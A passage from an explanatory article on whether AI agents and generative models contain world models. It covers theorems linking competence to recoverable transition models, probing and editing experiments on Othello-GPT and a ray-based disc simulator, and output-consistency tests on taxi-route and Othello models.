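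The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment with uncertain effects. She can't experiment on the patients to learn what works. To keep making good decisions after any such move, she needs to know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The theorem implies that a medical AI with the same ability must have learned these causal relationships just as accurately. It also implies that if the training data fit two opposite causal directions equally well, no learning method can guarantee good decisions after every change without further assumptions.

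### Reaching many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues ask a similar question about agents that face new goals in an unchanged environment. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can always see which state it is in. It can reach any state from any other through some series of actions. The probability P₍ss′₎(a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ stays the same over time. A world model here is an estimate P̂₍ss′₎(a) of these probabilities.

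A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a sequence might be to eventually reach the kitchen and then turn on the dishwasher in the next step. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent follows a deterministic policy, so it always acts the same way in the same circumstances. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. If the best possible agent succeeds 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

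Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door with probability 0.8, and an experimenter wants to find this number from the robot's behaviour. She has the robot switch on a green or a red lamp and then push the door ten times, closing it after each opening. The robot succeeds if it chose green and the door opens at most k times, or if it chose red and the door opens more than k times. After choosing a lamp, it can only make the ten pushes, so its choice depends on which result is more likely.

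The number of openings X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = r) = [10! / (r!(10 − r)!)] × 0.8ʳ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ʳ

If k is 7, the green option succeeds 32% of the time and the red option 68%, so an optimal robot chooses red. If k is 8, green succeeds 62% of the time and red 38%, so it chooses green. The experimenter sees the choice change at k = 8 and estimates the probability as 8/10.

A less competent robot's choices reveal less. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse option if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore still choose red at k = 8. At k = 9, the chances are 89% and 11%, so it must choose green. The experimenter's estimate is then either 0.8 or 0.9.

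For the general case, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy determines an estimate whose error satisfies

|P̂₍ss′₎(a) − P₍ss′₎(a)| ≤ √[ 2P₍ss′₎(a)(1 − P₍ss′₎(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each push adds two subgoals, one for going to the door and pushing it, and one for the result. The lamp adds one more, so a test with 100 pushes has depth n = 201. With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.32/180), or about 0.042, so the estimate must lie between about 0.76 and 0.84.

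Depth can make up for unreliability. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but does so for every goal up to depth 2,001, still reveals the door's probability to within 0.04. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the door opened on only 1% of pushes, the bound for 100 pushes and δ = 0.1 would be slightly more than 0.01, which is larger than the probability itself. A fairly competent agent could therefore act as if the door never opened.

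The theorem answers one part of Brooks's case against central models. The robot has to choose a lamp before it makes any pushes, so looking at the door again won't help. But the theorem does not require the agent to have a causal model. An agent could perfectly predict how often a running sprinkler and a wet lawn will occur together in the next step, and plan with those predictions, without its policy showing which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

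They tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For goals designed with a depth setting of 10, the average error fell from 0.171 with the least training to 0.066 with the most. With the most training and a depth setting of 300, it was 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still good when the agent did well on average. However, these agents were built to plan with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that agents built without a model acquire one.

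### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. One is that the agent is deterministic. Random choices can obscure some of what an agent's policy depends on, so the new theorem requires δ to be below one half. A robot that picks its lamp by tossing a fair coin has a 50% chance of success, whatever the door's probability. That is at least half the best possible chance, so the robot would meet the standard at δ = 0.5, even though its choices reveal nothing about the door's probability.

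Below that limit, the error still shrinks as goals get deeper, but the guarantee is weaker. For the door with P = 0.8, 100 pushes and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.066, compared with 0.042 for a deterministic agent.

The other assumption is that the agent can see the state it is in. The theorem still holds when several states look identical, and even when they all do. This is strange, because it seems to imply that a robot without working sensors must know its surroundings. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no skill in getting around. Since they have no time limit, a robot that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. It needs to know the probability only to make its first choice. If slow success counted for less, the result might no longer hold.

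The goals also refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to the agent's observations, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition probabilities. The extension therefore applies to an agent that someone else judges by what really happened. That standard is natural for a delivery robot but less natural for a system that judges its own progress.

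Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. An experimenter can ask the robot to choose between r openings in a row and s failures in a row, which have probabilities pʳ and (1 − p)ˢ. If an optimal robot prefers seven openings to one failure, but one failure to eight openings, then p must lie between 0.797 and 0.812. Each question compares only two sequences, so the theorem is harder to dismiss as a result about absurdly complicated goals.

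### What the theorems leave open

We can learn little from these results about a system that does one narrow task well. The pendulum table does its job, but no one can work out the effect of gravity from it. Richens and colleagues prove something similar about agents that pursue only goals for the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so even a perfect record of choices doesn't narrow down the probabilities.

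This matters for generative models because most of them are trained to predict, not to pursue goals. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, but these needn't amount to a model of the streets or game boards that the text describes. If a developer adds software that lets the model pursue long goals, and the combined system succeeds at enough of them, the theorem applies to that system, not to the model alone.

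A model that someone can extract from a policy also need not be a separate part of the system. Suppose Block's programmers wrote a table that listed the best action for every goal and every possible history. No entry would contain the door's probability, but an experimenter could still calculate it from the entries for the two lamps. This table contains a world model by the standard of Richens and colleagues, but it would not meet the stricter definition of an internal world model.

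Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They add that a network's activations must also contain this information, because the activations determine the policy. But the theorem doesn't establish what form the information takes, and finding out requires evidence from inside networks. The method can also miss knowledge, since an agent with an accurate model may plan badly and fail the test of competence.

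Richens and colleagues distinguish their method from theorems in economics that assign beliefs and preferences to anyone whose choices are consistent enough. Those theorems recover beliefs that would explain the choices, whether or not the beliefs are true. Richens and colleagues' method recovers the environment's real probabilities, which is possible only because the agent succeeds at so many goals. This is a good answer to the objection that the model is only an observer's interpretation, of a kind that could be given to almost any behaviour. That objection does apply to the theorem of Virgo and colleagues. A separate worry remains that few real systems have shown the competence that Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes.

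### When the two views converge

The theorems imply that the two views differ less as the range of tasks grows. Someone who cares only about usefulness, but wants good performance under every change or for every long goal, needs a system from which an accurate model can be extracted. Value equivalence gives a similar result, since a simulator that serves enough different purposes must get every transition right. Even a pendulum table that worked for all lengths and all strengths of gravity would need so many entries that anyone could recover the formula from them.

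When the range of tests is narrow, the two views still lead to different next steps. Supporters of the internal-model view have a reason to examine the system itself before anyone uses it elsewhere. Supporters of the usefulness view would widen the tests instead. The theorems partly support this approach, because broad success is evidence of an internal model even if nobody looks inside the system.

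Even wider tests fall short of what the theorems assume, which is that an agent does well under every change or on every goal of a given depth. Real tests cover only a sample and usually report an average. An agent can have an excellent average and still have learned almost nothing about events as rare as the opening of the door that opens on 1% of pushes. If such an event is a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked lorry, a good average does not show that the system is safe to use.

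## Reading and editing a model's internal state

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not show what form an agent's information about its environment takes or whether the agent uses it. Researchers try to answer those questions by reading a network's activations and then changing them. Board games give some of the clearest results, because anyone who knows the rules can work out the true state after every move and what effect each change should have.

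### Probes and interventions

Much of this work uses the game of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

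Suppose a researcher has a network that continues lists of Othello moves, and she wants to know whether its activations contain the board. She can find out in four steps:

1. She runs the network on thousands of games and records the activations in one layer after each move. A program that follows the rules tells her the true board at the same moment.
2. She trains a probe, a small predictor, to work out each square's contents from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of "black", "white" and "empty" and picks the highest. She tests it on games she kept back.
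3. She trains the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, whose internal numbers are still random. Even a random network passes on some information about the moves, so only the improvement over this baseline reflects what the network learned.
4. She changes the activations until the probe reads a different board, for instance one with a black disc at E6 instead of a white one. Then she lets the network finish its calculation and checks whether its predicted moves are legal on the changed board.

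The last step is an intervention, which is needed even when a probe succeeds. In their 2025 definition of a world model, Li and colleagues describe a layer whose activations have two parts. One part contains the state, but the later layers use only the other. A probe could read the state perfectly from the first part even though that part has no effect on the output. They think this could easily happen in practice, because a layer has so many activations that some weighted sum of them will often match a simple fact about the world.

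### Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li, the lead author of that definition, had earlier led the best-known experiment of this kind. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token stood for a square, but they didn't give the network the grid layout. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it wasn't repeating memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

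The best linear probe for classifying squares as black, white or empty was wrong about 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks themselves, had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and about 25% on the untrained one. The board was harder to read from a copy of Othello-GPT trained on a much smaller set of championship games, where the best probe had an error rate of 9.4%.

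To intervene, the researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matched the board they wanted, and repeated this in each later layer. If the changed board allowed eight moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. The average was 2.68 errors without an intervention and 0.12 with one.

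The paper also tested boards that no legal game can reach, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is its most impressive result, because the network can't have been trained on what follows such a board. It also supports the main claim of the internal-model view, since the network's representation of the board let it handle states outside its training data.

The linear probes did poorly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, while those for black and white never did better than 75%.

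Suppose a single activation is +1 when a square holds a disc belonging to the player about to move, and −1 when it holds the opponent's. Then +1 means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of activations and can't reverse its weights every other turn, so it fails to recover colour even though the information is there. A failed probe may mean only that the researcher has described the state differently from the way the network encodes it.

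The new description also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding a fixed list of numbers, taken from the probe, to the activations in each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

They also found signs that the network doesn't always derive legal moves from the board. If it did, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves, but from about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first. Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a rough rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions at this stage, which suggests that it combines the board with shortcuts.

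*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 analysis on the LessWrong forum, concluded that Othello-GPT computes even the state of the board with many local rules, each covering a particular pattern of moves and squares. If that is right, the network represents the board well but has no single general procedure for updating it. Local rules can be very accurate on ordinary games, but there is less reason to expect them to work on unusual ones.

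### Other networks and mixed rules

The basic finding holds in more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. In 2024, Adam Karvonen edited a chess-playing network's internal representation of the board, and the network then tended to make moves that were legal on the edited board.

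*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained single networks on two versions of Othello at once. In one pair, the second version flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, so the same list of moves can produce two different boards. Probes trained on one version could be used to edit the network's internal representation of the other version's board almost as well as that version's own probes. The network therefore seems to use largely the same representation for both games.

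A few components in the middle layers influence which rules the network applies when the moves so far fit both games. When Chawla and colleagues disabled these components, the total probability the network gave to legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability it gave to moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. Someone who looked only at the total for legal moves might not notice that the network had lost the mechanism it needs for these rare cases.

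### When a read-out counts as a world model

Under the 2025 definition, a world model is *learned* if the simple read-out that works on the activations fails on the raw input. It is *emergent* if a simple read-out from the network's output also fails. The second condition excludes unsurprising findings, such as information about a reviewer's mood in a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative, which must contain that information just before it answers.

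A world model is *causal* if the state it represents determines some aspect of the output. The neuron that tracked the mood of Amazon reviews was causal, because the network wrote negative text when researchers fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. It was only a partial model, since the reviewer's mood alone doesn't determine the next character. A causally *complete* model would determine the whole output, which Li and colleagues consider possible for small artificial tasks but unlikely for a system like ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems, they expect at most *local* world models, which work only for some kinds of input.

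Othello-GPT appears to meet, at least approximately, the conditions for a learned, emergent and causal model of the board. Real networks rarely meet these conditions exactly. According to the 2025 paper, if a network only comes close, its world model explains only part of its behaviour, and heuristics may account for the rest.

### What makes a board editable

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, California Institute of Technology, October 2026) tested whether a readable state is usually also editable, as Othello-GPT might suggest. The study varied the environment but kept the same network design, a transformer with eight blocks and about 25 million parameters. It counts a state as editable if changing the activations to match a new state produces the output that a real simulator would produce from that state.

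They trained networks on four versions of Othello. The first was the standard game, which averages 2.2 flips per move. The second let players place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, which reduced flips to 0.27 per move. The third and fourth used these two placement rules without any flipping.

They used three editors to change the activations z to new activations z*, given a target state s*:

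- **Pseudoinverse injection** uses a linear probe, whose reading is f(z) = Wz + b. It computes z* = z + αW⁺(s* − f(z)), where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the probe's weights. With α = 1, this is the smallest change that makes the probe read the target state exactly.
- **Gradient steering** uses a nonlinear probe and adjusts the activations in 100 small steps, each of which brings the probe's reading closer to the target. It repeats this at later points in the network.
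- **The inverse map** doesn't use a probe. It is a small network g trained in the opposite direction, from simulator states to activations, and it replaces the activations at one point with z* = g(s*).

None of the editors trained on examples of edited outputs, so a success can't come from having learned the answers.

Brodjian and colleagues scored each edit in two ways. The Edit Index covers only the parts of the output that the edit should change. If d₀ is the prediction's distance from the correct output for the old state, and d₁ is its distance from the correct output for the new one, then

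Edit Index = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁)

Suppose an edit should raise the probability of a move from 0 to 0.10, and the network gives it 0.08. Then d₀ is 0.08, d₁ is 0.02 and the index is +0.6. A perfect edit scores +1, and an output that still matches the old state scores −1.

Edit Fidelity covers the whole output, because an edit can make the intended change but damage the rest. It is 1 minus the ratio of the error with the edit to the error without it, with both errors measured against the correct output for the new state. If the edit reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.02, fidelity is 0.6. An edit that leaves the error unchanged scores 0. Brodjian and colleagues count an editor as successful if it reaches an index of +0.4 and a fidelity of 0.25.

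The table gives the Edit Index for each version of Othello, averaged over 1,000 edits that each changed the colour of one disc. It also shows how well linear probes could read the board from the network and directly from the list of moves. A probe score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing a square's most common contents.

| Version of Othello | Probe on moves alone | Probe on network | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
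|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

All three editors succeed on standard Othello, but none succeeds in the games without flipping, even though the probes read those boards better. The last row is the most extreme case. Under its rules, the discs form the same checkerboard of colours in every game, so a probe can get every colour right just by detecting which squares are occupied. Even a probe on an untrained network scores 1.000. The network never needs to represent colour separately from occupancy, and changing what the probe reads has almost no effect on the network's moves.

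Applying the 2025 definition would have given a warning here. Without flipping, probes read the board as accurately from the raw moves as from the network, so the board doesn't count as learned. The network trained on adjacent placement with flipping is harder to judge, because its board passes that test by a modest margin but can be edited successfully only with the inverse map.

The failure with adjacent placement and no flipping is also less complete than it looks in the table. Colour matters there, since players must place discs next to their own. Without flipping, the number of moves fixes the number of discs of each colour, so recolouring one disc produces a board that no game could reach. When Brodjian and colleagues swapped the colours of two discs and kept to reachable boards, the inverse map scored +0.88. It scored +0.86 on single discs if they trained it only on activations from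 the move at which they made the edit, but that map failed whenever it was the other player's turn. The network may well hold usable information about colour, but no editor could set it reliably throughout the game.

In the standard game, edits made with the inverse map work only after the fourth and fifth of the eight blocks. When Brodjian and colleagues stopped the last two blocks from attending to earlier moves, the predictions barely got worse. So the network seems to assemble the board in its first half and then work out the legal moves from it.

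### Discs seen through a fan of rays

Video and robotics involve continuous positions and partial views, so Brodjian and colleagues also built Rayworld. Two discs, one brighter than the other, move at constant speed across a flat area in front of an observer. The observer sends out a fan of 128 rays. Each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits neither, and these 128 values make one frame. A frame shows distance only indirectly, since a disc further away covers fewer rays and may be hidden behind the other.

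The simulator's state is eight numbers, the position and velocity of each disc in two dimensions. The network receives only frames as input, and it predicts the next one nearly as well as the best possible predictor. An edit moves one disc to a new place and leaves its velocity unchanged.

A linear probe recovers the eight numbers fairly well, with a score of 0.872. Yet pseudoinverse injection and gradient steering both fail to edit the model's predictions as intended, with Edit Indexes of −0.10 and −0.16 and fidelity near zero. With α = 1, the probe's output matches the new position exactly, but the predicted frame hardly changes. The inverse map, which starts from the same eight numbers, succeeds, with an Edit Index of +0.59 and a fidelity of 0.66.

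When Brodjian and colleagues passed the activations from intermediate points straight to the output layer, a rough version of the next frame had appeared after the third block, and most of it after the fifth. The inverse map works well from about the point where this picture forms, which suggests that it has not found a hidden record of where the discs are. Brodjian and colleagues hypothesize that the network shifts its recent frames forward and then refines the result, without computing positions in two dimensions. If so, the inverse map writes an approximation of the half-finished picture.

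Steering along probes improved when the probes predicted categories of positions instead of exact positions. It worked best when each category grouped positions that look the same to the observer. With only five rays and 14 such categories, pseudoinverse injection reached +0.51 and gradient steering +0.60. This fits the idea that the network encodes what the observer sees more directly than where the discs are.

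The inverse map may be all that someone needs to move discs around in generated frames. But its success means that a person can control a network through a simulator's variables even if the network doesn't represent them in that form, so such control doesn't prove that the network has an internal world model. Being able to read a state from the network also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

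### The smallest sufficient summary

To explain why Othello and Rayworld differ, Brodjian and colleagues use the idea of a causal state, from a field called computational mechanics. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future observations | x, u) = P(future observations | x′, u) for every u

Here u stands for future external inputs, such as the position of a camera. The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. In Othello, two move sequences that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, have identical futures, so they share a causal state.

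A simulator's full state is always enough for the best possible prediction, so the causal state never needs to add distinctions to it and can sometimes leave some out. In the version of Othello where every square has a fixed colour, the causal state can leave out colour. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that under the standard rules, few summaries simpler than the board predict equally well, whereas Rayworld allows a coarser summary than the eight numbers. They offer this as a definition of taking a shortcut. If it is right, a larger network wouldn't necessarily help, because training doesn't push a network that already predicts almost perfectly to learn distinctions that don't improve its predictions.

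The theory also suggests a remedy. If the network must handle more possible future inputs, its summary must preserve more distinctions. Brodjian and colleagues changed the viewpoint from frame to frame. The network had to compute its activations before it received the next viewpoint, then predict the frame from those activations alone. With eight rays, this raised pseudoinverse injection from +0.21 to +0.55 and gradient steering from −0.07 to +0.42, enough for both to succeed. With 128 rays, pseudoinverse injection rose only from −0.02 to +0.20. When the network could access all the earlier frames after receiving the viewpoint, the gain disappeared, as the theory predicts.

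The value-equivalence results have a similar logic, since a simulator that serves more purposes has to get more of the world right. The experiment is good evidence that training conditions affect editability, but weaker evidence for the explanation. Unlike the original network, the successful one faced unknown viewpoints and had to put everything it needed into one set of activations. Brodjian and colleagues don't compare it with a network that had only the second restriction, so that restriction may account for some of the gain.

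Another of their variants does not fit the theory well either. The network received five fixed views of the discs in every frame, which together determined the discs' positions. The causal state should then be close to the simulator's state. A linear probe did read the positions almost perfectly, but steering along the probes still failed. Brodjian and colleagues reply that a network with fixed views never has to handle an unknown view. That may be true, but the causal state determines only which distinctions a network must keep, not how its activations arrange them. A few recent frames can contain the same information as a list of positions and velocities, but in a form that is much harder to edit.

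The scores also cover only a single step. In a test on 32 Rayworld edits, the inverse map scored +0.61 on the next frame but −0.63 on the one after. A transformer rereads the earlier frames at each step, and they still show the disc on its old path. Brodjian and colleagues made edits last by having the network regenerate those frames to match the new position, which was possible because Rayworld's simple motion can be run backwards.

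All these networks are small, and the Caltech study used only one architecture. Researchers have begun to probe and edit video models in similar ways. But the full test needs a simulator that supplies the true state for training the editors and the correct output for judging each edit, and nobody has one for ordinary text or footage of a busy street.

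## Testing whether a model's outputs fit one consistent map

Probing and editing require access to a network's activations, which companies that sell language models rarely give. Vafa and colleagues designed a test that uses only outputs. A researcher needs the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens and the true rules of the domain, such as a street map. She then checks whether the model's outputs after many different histories all fit the same map.

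### Same state, same continuations

The test covers domains that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and token. A forbidden token leads to a permanent "reject" state. For a street map, the states are intersections, the tokens are turns, and a turn where there is no street is forbidden.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, provided the automaton has no redundant states. If two drivers reach the same corner by different routes, any onward route that is legal for one is legal for the other. If they reach different corners, some onward route is legal for only one of them, though it may need to be several turns long. A researcher can therefore check whether a model treats two histories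 as the same state by comparing the continuations it allows after each, without looking inside the model.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if, after every history, it accepts every legal next token and rejects every illegal one. But a model can be almost perfect on next tokens without having learned anything about the state. Their example is cumulative Connect-4, in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, ignoring any four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column.

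Suppose a model gives every column a probability of one seventh, whatever moves came before. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%. Every move is legal on those boards, so the model passes a next-move test in over 99% of states without any information about the board.

The problem appears in longer continuations. Suppose column 1 holds 995 discs on one board and 990 on another. Five more discs fit on both boards, but a sixth fits only on the second. The know-nothing model gives six more discs in column 1 the same probability on both boards, so it fails to distinguish the boards.

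### Compression and distinction on a small grid

Vafa and colleagues turn this idea into two measurements. Sequence compression measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Sequence distinction measures whether it correctly identifies how the allowed continuations differ after two histories that lead to different states. A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every token a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01.

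In a hypothetical town, nine intersections form a three-by-three grid. The streets run only east and south, and every ride goes from the northwest corner to the southeast corner. The histories "East, South" and "South, East" both lead to the centre. From there, a driver can finish with either "East, South" or "South, East".

Suppose a model accepts both legal endings after the history "East, South", but after "South, East" it gives another turn east a probability of only 0.004 and so rejects that ending. A researcher who samples endings after the first history and checks them after the second will find the disagreement, and the pair scores 0 for compression. A pair scores 1 only if every sampled ending passes, and compression precision is the average score over many pairs. The model would still pass the next-move test, because its most probable turn after "South, East" is south, which is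 legal.

The distinction test compares the centre with another intersection, such as the northeast corner, which a driver reaches by "East, East". The only legal route from there is "South, South". The shortest continuations that are legal from the centre but not from the corner are "East" and "South, East". Suppose the model accepts both from the centre and rejects "East" from the corner, but wrongly accepts "South, East" there. It has found one of the two real differences, so its distinction recall is 1/2. Its distinction precision is 1, because the one difference it found is real. Precision would be lower if the model also made distinctions that the map doesn't contain.

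### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tried these measurements on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, followed by an end-of-ride marker. The state is therefore the current intersection and the destination.

The researchers generated three kinds of routes. Shortest paths connected the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Noisy shortest paths connected the same points after random, traffic-like delays had changed which route was quickest. Random walks consisted of a random legal turn at every intersection. For each kind, they trained transformers with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters and studied the one that predicted unseen routes best, which was the smaller model for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two.

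All three models were excellent by the usual standards. The next turns they ranked highest were legal nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. The shortest-path model produced the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of points that weren't in the training data.

The new measurements gave different results. The table also includes a practical test in which the researchers replaced 10% of a model's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours, while keeping the destination reachable.

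| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

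When just 1% of turns were detours, the share of the shortest-path model's routes that were valid fell to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of all turns were detours, and 74% of the time when three quarters were.

The likely reason is that random walks show a model which moves are legal from almost anywhere, whatever the destination. A shortest path never includes a wrong turn, so a model trained only on shortest paths has no examples of recovering from one. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the random-walk model also had far more data and a larger network than the shortest-path model. But the noisy-path model had the same large network and over ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model, yet handled detours no better, which suggests that variety mattered more than quantity.

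Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their program kept the real intersections and added real streets wherever a route followed them. When a route made an illegal turn, the program added the false street that let the route continue for the most turns. The random-walk model's map had streets that ran in a different direction from their labels and streets that would need bridges to pass over others.

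To check whether a few slips in the routes would make any map drawn this way look bad, Vafa and colleagues took routes that followed the true map and changed random directions, producing the same proportion of faulty routes as the model had. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors had some systematic cause rather than being independent slips. Vafa and colleagues took that cause to be an incoherent internal map.

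### A good map and a lost driver

A driver with a perfect map also makes strange turns if she is wrong about where she is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk model and argue that its errors had this cause. They could reliably read the current intersection from the activations for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection next to its destination, the model chose the right turn from there in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% for edits towards random intersections. They also recovered most of the streets, using a probe that correctly identified the next intersection for 89% of legal turns.

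They explain that, in their view, the network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activations. On ordinary rides, the pattern for the true position dominates. On long rides that are still far from their destination, it weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The network may then produce a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the true one, and the map-drawing program records a false street. The overlap is greatest between intersections with the same legal turns, so many of these confusions still produce a legal turn.

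The rides used to draw the map were often of this difficult kind. They typically started 32 moves from their destinations, compared with 9 in training. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still 20 or more from the destination made up 5.4% of the states in these rides, compared with 0.1% in ordinary rides. They accounted for 57% of the turns that left the map.

Beckmann and colleagues then tested what a low compression score means. They took pairs of 12-move routes to the same intersection and changed only the destination. When the destination was 1 to 4 moves from that intersection, the compression score was 0.983. When it was 61 to 99 moves away, the score was 0.167, although the activations after both routes still gave the right intersection in 99.8% of cases. The low score must therefore come largely from errors later in the ride, rather than from the model treating the two routes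 as leading to different places.

This is a strong objection to treating compression as a measure of the map alone, but it is weaker as a complete explanation. When the researchers kept reinforcing the pattern for the correct position throughout each ride, compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on a harder detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from the shortest-path model, so its map seems to be poor as well as hard to use.

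Longer training helps too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used the same random-walk data but went through it six times instead of once. With standard training, compression was 0.65, and 85% of routes stayed valid when random detours replaced three quarters of the turns. They also trained a network to predict its own next final-layer activations from the current ones and the next turn, which encourages it to summarise the ride so far. This raised compression to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95%.

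Training a network to predict several turns at once also gave 95% with detours, but compression stayed at 0.64. A model can therefore become much better at handling detours without improving its compression score. However, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once improved compression on the shortest-path data.

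A model that loses track of its position is as unreliable for a taxi company as one with a bad map, but the remedies differ. If the model has a good map, training on long rides may be enough, whereas a model with a poor map needs training data that cover the missing streets.

### Where to set the threshold

The metrics also depend on the choice of ε. A turn with a probability of 0.012 after one route and 0.008 after another counts as accepted once and rejected once, though the difference would hardly matter to someone following the directions. A pair also fails if even one turn is rejected in any of 30 sampled continuations. If each continuation had 50 turns and each turn had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of failing, only 47% of pairs would pass, so a score near 0.5 can result from very rare disagreements.

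Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with other thresholds. For the random-walk model, compression precision was 0.16 at ε = 0.1, about 0.46 at 0.01, 0.79 at 0.0001 and 0.99 at 0.000001. At the lowest threshold, the model accepts so many illegal turns that its distinction recall falls to 0.11, but at 0.0001 recall was still 0.97. No threshold gives a perfect result, so the claim that the model's outputs are inconsistent still holds. How inconsistent they are depends heavily on the threshold the researcher chooses.

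The threshold causes a deeper problem for models trained on purposeful behaviour. A perfect predictor of shortest paths should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. The metrics count that as rejecting a legal turn, though the low probability may reflect only how unusual the turn would be. This may partly explain the shortest-path model's low distinction recall. It explains the detour results less well, because the researchers made the unusual turns themselves, and the model then gave directions that no street allowed.

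### Othello and seating puzzles

The same contrast between purposeful and random data appeared in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and one on random games. The random-game version scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, while the championship version scored 0.00 for compression. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's own moves, the championship version completed 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the random-game version.

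They also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" imply the same arrangement, so a consistent model should judge any further statement the same way after either description. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the highest compression precision of the eight models, at 0.53.

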